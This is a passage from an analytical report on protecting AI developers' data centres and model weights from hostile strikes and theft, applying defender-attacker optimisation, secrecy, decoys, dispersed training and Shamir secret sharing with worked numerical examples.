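A rival can respond to protection by changing targets, so the defender has to work out the rival's best response to a spending plan before committing to it. A pocket calculator is enough to do this for a few separate sites, but if the parts of the sites depend on one another, the defender needs a computer and data that may be hard to get.

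### Why an attacker is not a storm

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares protecting sites against chance with protecting them against an adversary, assuming that every extra dollar spent at a site reduces the risk there by the same amount. The best defence against chance concentrates the money on the sites where it prevents the most damage, while the best defence against an adversary spreads it to reduce the loss at the most exposed sites.

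Suppose three sites are worth 50, 30 and 20, and each 1% of the budget spent at a site cuts the chance of losing it in a strike by one percentage point. Either a storm will hit one site, with each equally likely, or an attacker will choose one to strike.

| How the defender divides the budget | Expected loss from the storm | Expected loss from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| All on the site worth 50 | 16.7 | 30 |
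| By value: 50%, 30%, 20% | 20.7 | 25 |
| 61.3%, 35.5%, 3.2% | 19.4 | 19.4 |

Spending everything on the most valuable site works best against the storm, but an attacker would then target the site worth 30. The last plan leaves the same expected loss at every site, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another. Dividing the money according to value, which Golany and colleagues describe as common practice, does worse than the last plan against both threats in this example.

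Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, report considerable confusion in the private sector between acts of nature and attacks by an enemy who watches the defences. They advise companies to clear this up before doing any analysis.

### Bringing down the worst loss

Protection usually has diminishing returns, because the first blast wall helps more than the tenth. A simple way to represent this is

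expected loss at a site = value × e^(−spending)

With no spending, a strike always destroys the site. One unit of spending cuts the chance of destruction to 37%, and two units cut it to 14%.

In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) analyses a defender who has to spend before a strategic attacker strikes. In the simplest case, where protecting one site does nothing for the others, the best plan is a minmax allocation, which minimises the worst loss the attacker can choose to inflict.

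With the same three sites and a budget of 1, the defender first spends 0.51 on the site worth 50, which lowers its expected loss to 30, level with the second site. The defender then splits the remaining 0.49 equally between the two, which keeps them level and lowers each to 23.5. The third site gets nothing because its expected loss would be only 20 even without protection. The best split is therefore about 0.755, 0.245 and 0, with a worst expected loss of 23.5.

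If the defender had divided the budget in proportion to value (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), the expected losses would have been 30.3, 22.2 and 16.4. The attacker would have struck the first site, and the money spent on the third would not have reduced the worst loss. The third site should get money only when the budget exceeds 1.32.

*A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) gives the same rule for two sites, equalising expected losses wherever the budget allows. Compared with protecting all targets equally, the best allocation reduces expected loss by 34% in the three-site example and by about 80% in a randomly generated example from *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026), which presents software for two-sided problems of this kind.

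With diminishing returns, the best plan against a storm that is equally likely to hit any site happens to be the same as the best plan against an attacker. The plans differ when the storm is more likely to hit some sites than others. If it had an 80% chance of hitting the smallest site and a 10% chance of hitting each of the others, the best plan would spend the whole budget on the smallest site. An attacker who saw this would destroy the site worth 50. A planner who takes the odds from where a rival struck last time ignores the rival's ability to choose a different target.

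Powell also considers spending that protects every site at once, such as intelligence work. For data centres, air defence over a whole region would be similar. In the three-site example, regional defence covers both of the exposed sites, so it should get some of the budget if a dollar spent on it adds more than half as much protection at each site as a dollar spent on that site alone.

### Sites best left without protection

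The third site gets no protection even though the defender values it. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, summarises research with Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson that found that leaving a valued site undefended can be the right choice even when the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. This is most likely when money is short and the sites differ widely in value.

The developer in the earlier examples, with one site holding 40% of its compute and six holding 10% each, fits this description. If the rival can strike once and the formula above holds, the small sites should get nothing until the large one has received 1.39 units, enough to cut its chance of loss to 25%. If the rival can strike many times, the best allocation can be quite different.

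Leaving sites out is politically difficult. Bier notes that Congress guaranteed every American state 0.75% of the national grants for terrorism preparedness, whatever its risk. A separate programme for the cities at highest risk grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. A national programme to protect data centres could easily expand to lower-risk sites in the same way.

A site can also be too secure, because protecting it may divert an attack to a more valuable one. Suppose a developer has a showpiece data centre in the capital, worth 20 to the developer, and a remote training site, worth 100. A strike on the training site would succeed half the time, whatever the developer does. There is a 70% chance that the rival values the two sites equally, and a 30% chance that it wants publicity and values the showpiece ten times as much as the training site. If a strike on the showpiece would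 succeed only 1% of the time, even a publicity-seeking rival will attack the training site, and the developer's expected loss is 50. If it would succeed 10% of the time, a publicity-seeking rival will attack the showpiece instead, and the expected loss falls to about 36.

The example is a good reason not to spend the last of the budget strengthening the showpiece further, though few developers would go as far as weakening an occupied building to attract an attack. Bier also finds that one defender covering all the sites does better than separate owners who each protect their own, because each owner's shelters divert attacks to the others' sites.

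All this assumes that the rival will attack. Wu and Amin (2018), in *Securing Infrastructure Facilities*, ask when visible protection can prevent an attack altogether. In their model, a site is vulnerable only if the damage from a successful attack would exceed what the attack costs the rival. If an attack costs 10, sites worth 50, 30 and 20 need protection that works at least 80%, 67% and 50% of the time, while a site worth 8 needs none. To prevent an attack, the defender has to reach the threshold at every vulnerable site, because the rival will attack if even one falls short.

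When it is too expensive to protect every site well enough to deter an attack, the best plan is to accept an attack and leave at least one site below its deterrence threshold. If an attack costs the rival only 1% of the damage it would do, protection must be 99% effective to deter it. Drones are cheap compared with data centres, so most owners probably can't deter an attack this way and should plan to limit the loss.

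### Defend, attack, operate

In these models each site stands alone, and its loss does a fixed amount of harm. Inside a data centre, the harm from losing a transformer depends on whether there is another one and whether the rival has hit that too. Brown and colleagues, at the US Naval Postgraduate School, developed the defender-attacker-defender model for systems like this. It has three stages:

1. The defender chooses what to protect, within a budget.
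2. The attacker sees the choice and picks the attack that will do the most harm, within its own limits.
3. The defender runs what is left as well as possible, for example by switching to a second power feed or moving work to another site.

In symbols, the defender is solving

min over w, max over x, min over y of f(w, x, y)

where w is the protection plan, x the attack, y the way of running the system afterwards and f the resulting loss. The calculation starts from the last stage, because neither side can judge an attack without knowing how well the operator could cope with it.

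The defender needs to choose a set of assets to protect together, and a ranked list can't always provide the best set. On a ranked list, the best three assets are always the best two plus one more. Brown and colleagues give the example of a town placing bomb-disposal trucks. With one truck, the town would choose the most central garage, but with two it would choose two other places and leave the centre empty.

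With this model, the planner also needs no threat rating for each asset. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, reject fixed probabilities of attack when the attacker can react to the defences. The planner instead works out the most damage the attacker could do with each plausible number of strikes.

### North and South

Suppose a developer has two sites. North holds 60% of the developer's compute, in three chip halls of 20% each, and has two substations, either of which can power the whole site. South holds 40%, in two halls of 20% each, and has one substation. A substation takes 30 months to replace. One strike on a chip hall removes 20% of the compute for 18 months. Protection always works, and the developer can afford to protect one asset.

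If nothing is protected and the rival has one strike, it destroys South's substation, for a loss of 40 × 30 = 1,200 capacity-months. Hitting one of North's substations would cause no loss because the other would take over. If the developer protects South's substation, the worst the rival can do is destroy a chip hall, for a loss of 20 × 18 = 360 capacity-months.

With two strikes, the rival can destroy both of North's substations, for a loss of 60 × 30 = 1,800. Protecting South's substation leaves this attack open. If one of North's substations is protected instead, the rival's best attack is to destroy South's substation and one of North's chip halls, for a loss of 1,200 + 360 = 1,560.

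| What the developer protects | Worst loss from one strike | Worst loss from two strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| South's substation | 360 | 1,800 |
| One of North's substations | 1,200 | 1,560 |
| South's substation and one of North's | 360 | 720 |

What to protect first therefore depends on how many strikes the rival can make. A developer that expects one strike should start with South's substation, but if it expects two, it should start with a substation whose loss in peacetime would have no noticeable effect.

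But protecting North when the rival has only one strike is the worse mistake. It adds 840 capacity-months to the loss, while protecting South when the rival has two strikes adds 240. A developer who wants the lowest expected loss should therefore protect South unless it thinks the chance of two strikes is above 78%. If it planned only for the rival's full strength, it would protect North even when that chance was lower.

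The table also shows that judging a programme by its first results can be a mistake. Against two strikes, protecting one asset saves 240 capacity-months, and protecting a second saves another 840. Protecting a third would save nothing, because the rival could still destroy two chip halls. Brown, Carlyle and Wood expect this general pattern, in which small budgets have little effect, larger ones bring a steep improvement, and returns then diminish. They suggest showing decision-makers the worst loss at every budget, to make clear where the steep improvement ends.

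The third stage can also change the figures. Suppose North has room and power for half of South's chips, and moving them takes six months. If South's substation were destroyed, the developer would then lose 40 × 6 capacity-months in the first six months and 20 × 24 over the next 24, or 720 in total instead of 1,200. The developer would get this reduction without building anything at South, as long as the rival didn't also hit the spare space at North.

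### How a computer finds the answer

The developer has eight assets, so there are only 28 pairs for a rival to attack. With 100 assets and enough money to protect ten, there are about 17 trillion possible plans, and nobody could test each one against every attack. Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, describe a method that builds up a short list of dangerous attacks instead. For North and South with two strikes, it goes as follows:

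1. With nothing protected, the worst attack is on North's two substations, for 1,800.
2. The best defence against that attack is to protect one of the two, which stops it completely.
3. The worst attack on this new plan is South's substation and a chip hall at North, for 1,560.
4. The computer now looks for the plan that does best against both attacks on the list. Protecting one of North's substations is still the best, because protecting anything else would leave the first attack at 1,800.

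No plan can do better than 1,560 against these two attacks, and the developer already has a plan that does no worse than that against any attack. So the search can stop after examining two of the 28 attacks. On larger systems the list grows longer, and each step can be slow.

A developer could build all of this in stages. Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014), in *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*, recommend starting with a model of how the system runs on an ordinary day. The planner then adds the possible damage, then an attacker who chooses the worst of it, and finally the protective measures. Each stage is useful by itself. For instance, the developer could use the ordinary-day model to check whether North's second substation can carry the whole site.

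### What grids, bridges and red teams taught

Brown and colleagues tested the full model on an invented power grid with 69 lines, where the attacker could cut four and the defender could protect eight. With no protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour. The best plan reduced that to $421,028 and protected only two of the four lines cut in that attack. A cautious planner might protect all four of those lines first and then use the other four protections as well as possible, but the worst attack would then cost $538,192 an hour, almost 28% more than under the best plan.

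Alderson and colleagues used the seven bridges of Königsberg to show how much the assumed number of strikes matters. In their traffic model, the average journey takes 37.6 minutes. Destroying the most important bridge raises this to 46.8 minutes, which a city could tolerate, but destroying the worst pair raises it to 82.1. Officials who tested the loss of only one bridge might conclude that the city was already well defended.

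By 2011, students at the Naval Postgraduate School had carried out more than 150 red-team exercises, in which they played the attacker. Teams of military officers collected public information about a real system, built a model of it and looked for the most damaging attack. Brown and colleagues report that public sources often supplied everything the teams needed. The most damaging attacks were often not obvious. Road networks coped well with damage, while fuel pipelines were very fragile.

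Companies could sometimes make their supply chains much safer at little cost by moving spare capacity to a better place. In an exercise on part of an American oil reserve, protecting a connected core of pipes and pumps meant that an attacker would have to destroy at least seven other components to push output below half. The equivalent at a data centre might be protecting one complete path from the grid to a chip hall, with its breaker, transformer and cooling. If the same number of protected parts were scattered around the site, an attacker could still break every path.

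The exercises tested models, not real defences against real attackers. They are good evidence that people relying on intuition miss dangerous combinations, but they don't show how often an attacker would find those combinations.

### Hospitals and air defence in 2026

*A Defender-Attacker-Defender Model for Optimizing the Resilience of Hospital Networks to Cyberattacks* (Helfrich and Grass, 2026) applied the method to 62 hospitals in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. The defender could pay for capacity-sharing agreements, backup capacity such as old but working equipment, and stronger computer security. The best plan put 72% of the budget into sharing agreements, 27% into backup capacity and less than 1% into computer security. The worst attack on this plan still cut capacity by up to 20% a day for two weeks, and the hospitals needed 76 days to clear the delays.

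The measures worked much better together than separately. In a smaller test with four hospitals, sharing agreements alone reduced overall harm only to 93% of its level with no preparation, backup capacity alone reduced it to 39%, and all three measures together reduced it to 15%. A ranking that scored each measure separately would have put sharing agreements last. AI developers have a similar choice between strengthening each site and arranging to use one another's spare chips, and these results suggest testing the two together.

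The method is now useful for real networks, but the calculation for 62 hospitals took five days on a powerful computer. That is fast enough for setting an annual budget but far too slow for decisions during an attack.

Speed is possible if the defender already knows where the attack will fall. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, published in November by a researcher at Ukraine's Glushkov Institute of Cybernetics, gives a formula for sharing out air defences among sites:

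expected loss = sum over all sites of value × (1 − (1 − (1 − p)^x)^a)

Here p is the chance that one air-defence unit stops one drone, x is the number of units at the site, and a is the number of drones aimed at it. The chance that the units stop a given drone is 1 − (1 − p)^x. Raising this to the power a gives the chance that they stop every drone, and one minus that result is the chance that at least one gets through.

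Suppose two sites are worth 60 and 40, the defender has three units, each with a 50% chance of stopping each drone that attacks its site, and the rival has two drones. If the defender knows that both drones are heading for the larger site, it should put all three units there, for an expected loss of 14. But a rival who saw this could send one drone to each site and raise the expected loss to 47.5. Putting two units at the larger site and one at the smaller would limit the expected loss to 35, wherever the rival sent its drones.

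Norkin allows for uncertainty by listing several possible attacks and giving each a probability. This makes sense for planning tonight's defence against a raid already on radar, or against a rival whose habits change slowly. The method is risky for anything that stays in place long enough for the rival to study it. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005), in *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, instead assume that the attacker knows where the interceptors are, so they choose positions that limit the worst damage an attack could do.

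### What the defender doesn't know

A rival may value targets differently from the defender. It might attack a famous building rather than an important one, or the sites that serve an army rather than the one training the next model. Powell (2009) shows in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* that a defender who knows the attacker's values should use them instead of its own in the minmax calculation.

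The best split can leave the defender's most valuable site unprotected. Suppose the rival's values for the three sites are the reverse of the defender's, at 20, 30 and 50. The best split is then 0, 0.245 and 0.755. The rival still has no reason to attack the unprotected site, and the defender's expected loss is only 9.4. But if the defender has misjudged the rival's values, it could lose the full 50.

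If the defender allocates protection using its own values, its expected loss can't exceed 23.5, whatever the rival wants. Alderson and colleagues prefer this cautious approach because nobody can check experts' beliefs about an attacker's true aims. It is clearly the better choice for a developer without good intelligence, although it spends some money protecting sites that the rival would never have attacked.

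Real shelters sometimes fail. With one strike, protection at South's substation has to work 70% of the time to reduce the expected loss there to 360, the same as for a chip hall. Making it more reliable than that does not reduce the worst-case loss, because the rival would attack a hall instead. With two strikes, protection at one of North's substations has to work only 13% of the time to make South the better target, because the rival has to destroy both of North's substations to gain anything. A cheap, unreliable shelter can therefore be enough where there is already a backup, but a single point of failure needs a reliable one.

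These figures are averages. An expected loss of 360 capacity-months at South represents a 30% chance of losing 1,200. A developer that could not survive the larger loss should strengthen the shelter more than the expected loss alone would justify.

Data on which assets depend on which may be the hardest to get. Landlords and electricity companies hold part of it, and electricity companies have good reasons not to share maps of their grids. Helfrich and Grass had public reports on the hospitals' services and staff, but had to generate the details of the hospitals' computer networks by sampling. Their finding that computer security should get less than 1% of the budget therefore depends partly on simulated network data.

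Simplified models can be less reliable than they look. Alderson and colleagues criticise studies of power grids that ignore the physics of electric current, and recommend using the models that engineers in each industry already trust. A developer could ask its electricity company to run the calculation and report only the results, which would not show where the equipment is. For North and South, the results would be how many substations have to fail before each site stops, how much compute would stop, and for how many months.

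Even a defender with good data faces a dilemma when acting on it. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) considers a defender who knows better than the attacker how weak a site is. Extra protection reduces the damage from an attack there, but a sudden burst of construction could also show the rival where the weak point is. If North's second substation has never carried the full load, for example, the developer might do better to fix that quietly before starting any protective construction.

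## Using secrecy, decoys and dispersal

The calculations so far assumed that the rival can see every shelter and air-defence unit before it strikes. This is the safe assumption for shelters, whose concrete takes months to pour. But air-defence units, files and computing work can all be moved, and a rival that doesn't know where they are may waste much of its attack.

### Hiding which sites have a defence

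Preferential defence means concentrating limited defences on some targets without letting the attacker know which. *Preferential Strategies* (Matheson, 1966), a report for the US Air Force, studies a defender with a limited number of interceptors, each of which stops one incoming weapon. The attacker knows how many interceptors there are but not where they are, and neither side can change its plan once the attack begins.

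Suppose a developer has ten equal sites and five interceptors, and the rival has ten weapons, each of which destroys a site unless an interceptor stops it. If the rival can see the interceptors, the developer does best by putting one at each of five sites. The rival destroys the five undefended sites with five weapons and two of the defended ones with two weapons each, so three sites survive. Any other placement saves fewer sites, and putting all five interceptors at one site saves only that site.

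Now suppose the developer picks the five sites at random and keeps the choice secret. A site that the rival leaves alone survives. A site attacked by one weapon survives half the time, because half the sites have an interceptor, and a site attacked by two or more is lost. The chance that a site attacked by a weapons survives is therefore at least 1 − a/2. Adding this up over ten sites and ten weapons gives

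expected survivors ≥ 10 − 10/2 = 5

The rival can't do better by spreading its weapons or concentrating them. If it sends one to each site, the interceptors stop five. If it sends two to each of five sites, it destroys those five and leaves the others untouched. The developer can't save more than five sites when the rival sends one weapon to each, since five interceptors can't stop more than five weapons. The result holds even if the rival knows how many interceptors there are and that the developer chose the sites at random, as long as it doesn't know which sites were chosen.

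In a larger example, Matheson gives the attacker 600 weapons and the defender 600 interceptors to protect 480 targets. The defender's best secret plan leaves 140 targets with no interceptors and gives another 140 one each, another 140 two each and the last 60 three each. The attacker can then expect to destroy 175 targets. If it could see where the interceptors were, it could destroy at least 300, however the defender placed them.

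Strauch's 1967 RAND study, *"Shell Game" Aspects of Mobile Terminal ABM Systems*, compares hidden and visible interceptors in a scenario with 1,000 targets and 3,000 warheads.

| Interceptors | Targets saved if visible | Targets saved on average if hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 400 |
| 3,000 | 250 | 571 |

Hiding the interceptors helps most when the defender needs to save only a small share of its targets. Suppose the developer with ten sites faces 20 weapons and needs one site to survive. If the interceptors are visible, it needs eleven, because destroying every site takes ten weapons plus one for each interceptor. By Strauch's formula, three hidden interceptors would save one site on average, though by chance they could save none.

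These plans depend on knowing roughly how many weapons will come. If the developer prepares for ten and 20 come, the rival can send two to each site, and single interceptors at five sites would save none of them. The developer could instead put two of the five interceptors at each of two random sites and one at a third. On average, at least three sites would then survive ten weapons, and at least 1.5 would survive 20. *Robust preallocated preferential defense*, by Bracken, Brooks and Falk, looks for compromises like this that do well over a range of attack sizes, though they may not be the best against any one of them.

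### When to show a defence

Bier reports an apparently opposite result, that a defender generally does better by making its allocation public. A defender that goes public can still choose the allocation it would have chosen in secret, so it should do at least as well. It may do better, because visible protection can divert or deter an attack.

The two results rest on different assumptions. In Bier's model, the rival attacks one site and the defender can divide protection into amounts of any size, but an interceptor can't be divided. With two equal sites, one weapon and one interceptor, the rival destroys the undefended site if the interceptor is visible. If the defender chooses which site to defend by coin toss and keeps the choice secret, the rival attacks the defended site half the time. If the defender could instead split its protection so that each site stopped the weapon half the time,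 it would do equally well without secrecy. Bier similarly says that when there are too few air marshals for every flight, it is better to keep secret which flights have one.

Visible defences steer an attack away from a site, which is useful when sites differ in value and the rival can strike only a few. Hidden defences make a large attack wasteful, because the rival sends too many weapons to undefended sites and too few to defended ones. A developer that has one vital site and expects one strike should therefore protect that site openly. A developer with many similar sites facing dozens of drones gains more from secrecy. It can also announce how many air-defence units it has, which may discourage an attack, without saying where they are.

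Brown and colleagues used a computer model, JOINT DEFENDER, to estimate the value of secrecy in their 2005 missile-defence study. In its harder scenario, North Korea attacks twelve targets in South Korea and Japan, some of them several times. The study measures damage in points based on the value of each target.

| What the attacker can't see | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all defences are visible) | 456.1 |
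| Which interceptors will meet which missiles | 394.4 |
| That, and where the ships are | 355.5 |
| Any of the defences | 152.2 |

Compared with full visibility, complete secrecy cuts damage by two-thirds, while hiding only the interceptor plans cuts it by 14%. The 14% is more relevant to most defenders, because they can't hide everything. Even that may be too high, because the model assumes that the attacker plans against the defences it can see and never suspects that there are more. The attacker in Matheson's model does allow for hidden interceptors. Hiding the ships also brought almost no benefit when the attacker could move its launchers unseen.

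### What an AI developer can hide

A developer can't hide a large campus. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that multi-gigawatt data centres are easy to track because of their size. SemiAnalysis has used images of a campus to judge which building probably holds the training chips.

A rival can find a developer's campuses more easily than it can tell which one runs the leading project, where the backup copies are, and which site would take over after an attack. Suppose a developer has ten equal campuses and the rival can destroy three. The rival is certain to destroy the project if it knows which site runs it, but has only a 30% chance if it has to guess.

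Secrecy works only if several sites could do the same work. The developer in the earlier examples, with one large site and six small ones, gains little by refusing to say where it trains its largest model, because a rival can guess that it uses the large site.

The defender also has to change the secret faster than the rival can discover it. Strauch assumes that the defender can move its interceptors in less time than the attacker needs to find them and act on the information. A defender can easily move a finished model that quickly, since copying its weights takes about an hour, but not a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. It is therefore more practical to hide where work will go after an attack than where it is now.

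A developer has to test its secret backup site, but the test could reveal which site it is. The developer could instead test several sites and then randomly choose the order in which they would take over.

Bier warns that protecting a site can also show a rival that the defender values it. A new shelter at only one of ten similar campuses would suggest that the secret project is there. Building the same shelter at three campuses costs more, but leaves the rival with three possible locations.

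### Decoys

Decoys add false targets instead of hiding real defences. If the developer with ten real sites built ten perfect imitations, ten weapons would destroy five real sites on average, even with no interceptors. Five hidden interceptors gave the same result. With both the decoys and the interceptors, 7.5 real sites would survive on average.

The combination works well because the attacker has to overcome possible interceptors at every site, including the empty ones. Strauch considers a defender who wants 500 of its 1,000 missile launchers to survive an attack by 3,000 warheads. Without decoys, the defender needs 2,500 interceptors. With 1,000 empty launch sites that the attacker can't tell from the real ones, it needs 1,000, so each empty site replaces 1.5 interceptors.

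A convincing imitation of an AI campus would be expensive, unlike an empty launch site, because it would need a large building, a power line, and cooling equipment that gives off heat. Transformers are scarce, so using real ones in a decoy would leave fewer for the sites it was meant to protect.

The most convincing decoy for a leading AI project is probably another working data centre of the same design. But an attack on the decoy would hit computing that other people use, which might include a hospital service. A developer would struggle to justify deliberately drawing fire onto its customers' work, so it makes more sense to keep the project's location secret than to spread false information about it.

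Decoys are cheaper and less dangerous when the threat is theft. Bier describes "honey pots", computers that appear to hold valuable information but don't. A developer could store false weight files on such machines to waste a thief's time, and set an alarm to go off when someone opens the files.

### Training across several sites

Dispersal means spreading the work over distant sites so that no single hit stops all of it. Serving users is easier to disperse than training, because chips used for training have to keep exchanging results.

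Developers have begun to train across sites, mainly because they can't get enough power in one place. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes the practice as increasingly common, and *ScaleAcross* (2026) lists resilience among the reasons for it. However, some of this dispersal offers little protection. The 100,000-chip cluster in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) spans several buildings, but they are so close together that a rival who can reach one can reach them all. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reported in November 2026 that networks for linking whole regions were only starting to appear.

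Dispersing a training run across many sites may slow it only slightly. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run that uses ten gigawatts across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The chips would repeatedly calculate for almost five seconds, then spend up to a quarter of a second exchanging results. Even if calculation stopped during each exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

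*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) is less optimistic and warns that delays over tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce the useful work chips do. The difference probably depends on how long the chips calculate between exchanges of data. A quarter-second delay would add 5% to a five-second calculation but 50% to a half-second one.

The bigger problem for a defender is that the sites in Epoch AI's design have to exchange results at every step, so losing any one of them would stop the run until engineers reorganised it. Cutting a cable could also interrupt the run. *PowerScale* (2026) describes another arrangement, Microsoft's "AI superfactory", which divides the model itself among sites over dedicated links, so each site is again necessary to the others. Both designs still have an advantage over a single campus, because most of the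 chips would survive the loss of one site and training could restart from a checkpoint.

Decoupled DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, comes closer to what a defender needs. The method, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), divides the chips into groups, each of which trains its own complete copy of the model on different data. Each group regularly sends its changes, one piece of the model at a time, to a central program that combines them and returns the result. The program doesn't wait for groups that have stopped. When a group comes back, it copies the current state from another group and carries on.

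*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a test of this method on 1.2 million simulated chips. Each chip failed about once a year, so there was more than one failure a minute across the system. With the chips split into eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training, even when that could continue without the failed chips. The resulting models scored about the same. The method also kept training after losing whole groups, and the developers used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over fairly ordinary network links.

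This is good evidence that a training run can survive the loss of a site, but not yet that a frontier run can. The largest models have around a trillion parameters, some 80 times as many as the model tested. The simulated chips also came back after a while, whereas a bombed site might be out for two years. A developer would also have to avoid running the central program in only one building, or the rival could stop every group by destroying that building. Each group's copy of the model is also one more copy that a thief could steal.

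If the method works at full scale, even a modest risk of attack would justify the lost speed. Suppose a developer can put all its chips on one campus, or spread them evenly over ten sites and train 5% more slowly. The rival can destroy three sites. A single hit would stop the campus, but the seven surviving sites would still train at about 66% of the campus's original speed. Ignoring construction costs, dispersal gives more training on average if the chance of an attack is above about 7%.

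Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because dispersed training is more complicated and needs more permits. A developer also probably can't hide its training by spreading it across thousands of small, borrowed computers on the public internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that projects that train over the internet are growing about twentyfold a year but are unlikely to gather as much compute as a frontier developer this decade.

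*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that dispersal also makes it harder for outsiders to detect and shut down AI work. This helps against a saboteur, but it also hampers regulators and could alarm a rival who already suspects a secret project.

### How secrets get out

A defender may not know that an attacker has discovered its interceptors' positions. In Matheson's 480-target example, an attacker who discovered them could destroy 340 targets instead of 175. That is more than the 300 it could destroy under the best visible plan, because the secret plan leaves so many targets undefended. Even so, the defender loses fewer targets on average with the secret plan unless the chance of discovery is above about 76%. With ten sites and five interceptors, the developer loses two more sites if the positions are discovered, but it still does no worse than with the best visible plan.

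A defender who expects the attacker to learn its plan can choose one that still works when the attacker knows it. *Nationwide Defense Against Nuclear Weapons* (Karr, 1981) studies such a plan for weapons that arrive one after another. The plan gives each of a chosen number of incoming weapons the same chance of destroying the target, so knowing it doesn't help the attacker find a moment when the defence is weaker.

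Electricity use may reveal more about what a site is doing than satellite images, which show construction. Epoch AI notes that training draws fairly steady power, while the power used for research and serving users fluctuates far more. Anyone with access to a site's meter readings might be able to tell whether a large training run is under way there. A developer could make this harder by mixing training with other work at every site, though this would be somewhat less efficient.

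Many people outside the company also know which of its data centres are connected. Transformer quotes the founder of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft has signed more than $10 billion of deals with fibre companies to connect its data centres. The contractors who lay the cables know which sites they are connecting, and a very large link between two sites suggests that the sites are used together to train models.

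Official files contain some information about a site before it opens. American requests for grid connections above 200 megawatts take more than 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI, so a site's location and size may be on record for years. Permits and reports to investors can contain further details, depending on the country. A developer should assume that a rival has read all these documents, and check whether together they identify the site it wants to keep secret.

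Where the law allows, a company can publish only company-wide totals and give details of individual sites only to the regulator. Google has disclosed that it trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, but Transformer notes that it is unclear how many there were or how far apart they were. A rival would learn from this disclosure that destroying one site might not be enough, but not which sites to attack.

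## Backing up model weights without making them easier to steal

A developer can guard against the destruction of its finished model weights by keeping a dozen copies, but each copy gives a thief another chance to steal them, because any one copy is enough.

Let q be the chance that an attack destroys a particular copy, and p the chance that a thief gets it. If what happens to one copy doesn't affect the others, a developer with n copies faces

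chance of losing the model = q^n

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the earlier example, where q = 0.3 and p = 0.02, going from one copy to three cuts the chance of loss from 30% to 2.7% but raises the chance of theft from 2% to 5.9%.

A second copy cuts the chance of loss by 21 percentage points and raises the chance of theft by about two points, so it makes sense unless a theft would be more than about 11 times as bad as a loss. A third copy makes sense only if a theft would be no more than about three times as bad as a loss, and a fourth only if a theft would be no worse than a loss.

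A developer that loses its weights may be able to train the model again, but it can't undo a theft, and RAND warns that whoever has the weights can use the model without restrictions or monitoring. For a model that could help someone build a weapon, a theft might well be more than 11 times as bad as a loss. By these formulas, the owner of such a model should keep only one copy and accept a 30% chance of losing it, though few owners would be happy with that risk.

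### Dividing a backup into parts

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes the same problem for encryption keys. A key kept in one place is easy to lose, but keeping copies in several places makes it easier to steal. Shamir's solution was to divide the key into n parts so that any k of them can rebuild it, but fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of five parts should be enough to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. The parts are the heights of the line at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 13, 16, 19 and 22. Anyone with two parts can draw the line through them and read its height at x = 0, which is 7. One part isn't enough, because lines through a single point can have any height at x = 0. To require three parts, the owner uses a parabola. Real systems calculate with remainders after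 division by a large prime number, so that every possible secret remains equally likely to anyone with too few parts.

With two of five parts needed, the developer loses the backup only if an attack destroys at least four parts:

0.3^5 + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3^4 = 3.1%

A thief has to steal at least two:

1 − 0.98^5 − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98^4 = 0.4%

| Backup | Chance of loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 30% | 2% |
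| Three full copies | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Five parts, any two rebuild it | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Five parts, any three rebuild it | 16% | 0.01% |
| Seven parts, any three rebuild it | 2.9% | 0.03% |

Two-of-five splitting makes both loss and theft less likely than keeping a single copy does. It protects against loss almost as well as three full copies, with about a fifteenth of the chance of theft. Nobody knows the true chances of theft and destruction at each site, but the advantage over a single copy holds as long as the chance of theft is below about 13% and the chance of destruction is below about 87%.

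Shamir's method also lets the owner issue new parts for the same secret. A part stolen last year and one stolen this year then lie on different lines, so a thief can't combine them. Suppose the 2% chance of theft at each site is annual. Over five years, the chance that a thief collects two parts that work together is 7.6% if the parts never change, but 1.9% if the owner replaces them every year and the sites delete the old ones.

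The developer can split either the weights file itself or the key to an encrypted copy. Each part of a split file is as large as the original, so a five-terabyte model split into five parts would take up 25 terabytes, which would cost little compared with training. Splitting the key is more convenient because a key is short enough to fit on a card, but each site then also needs the whole encrypted file.

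### If someone breaks the encryption

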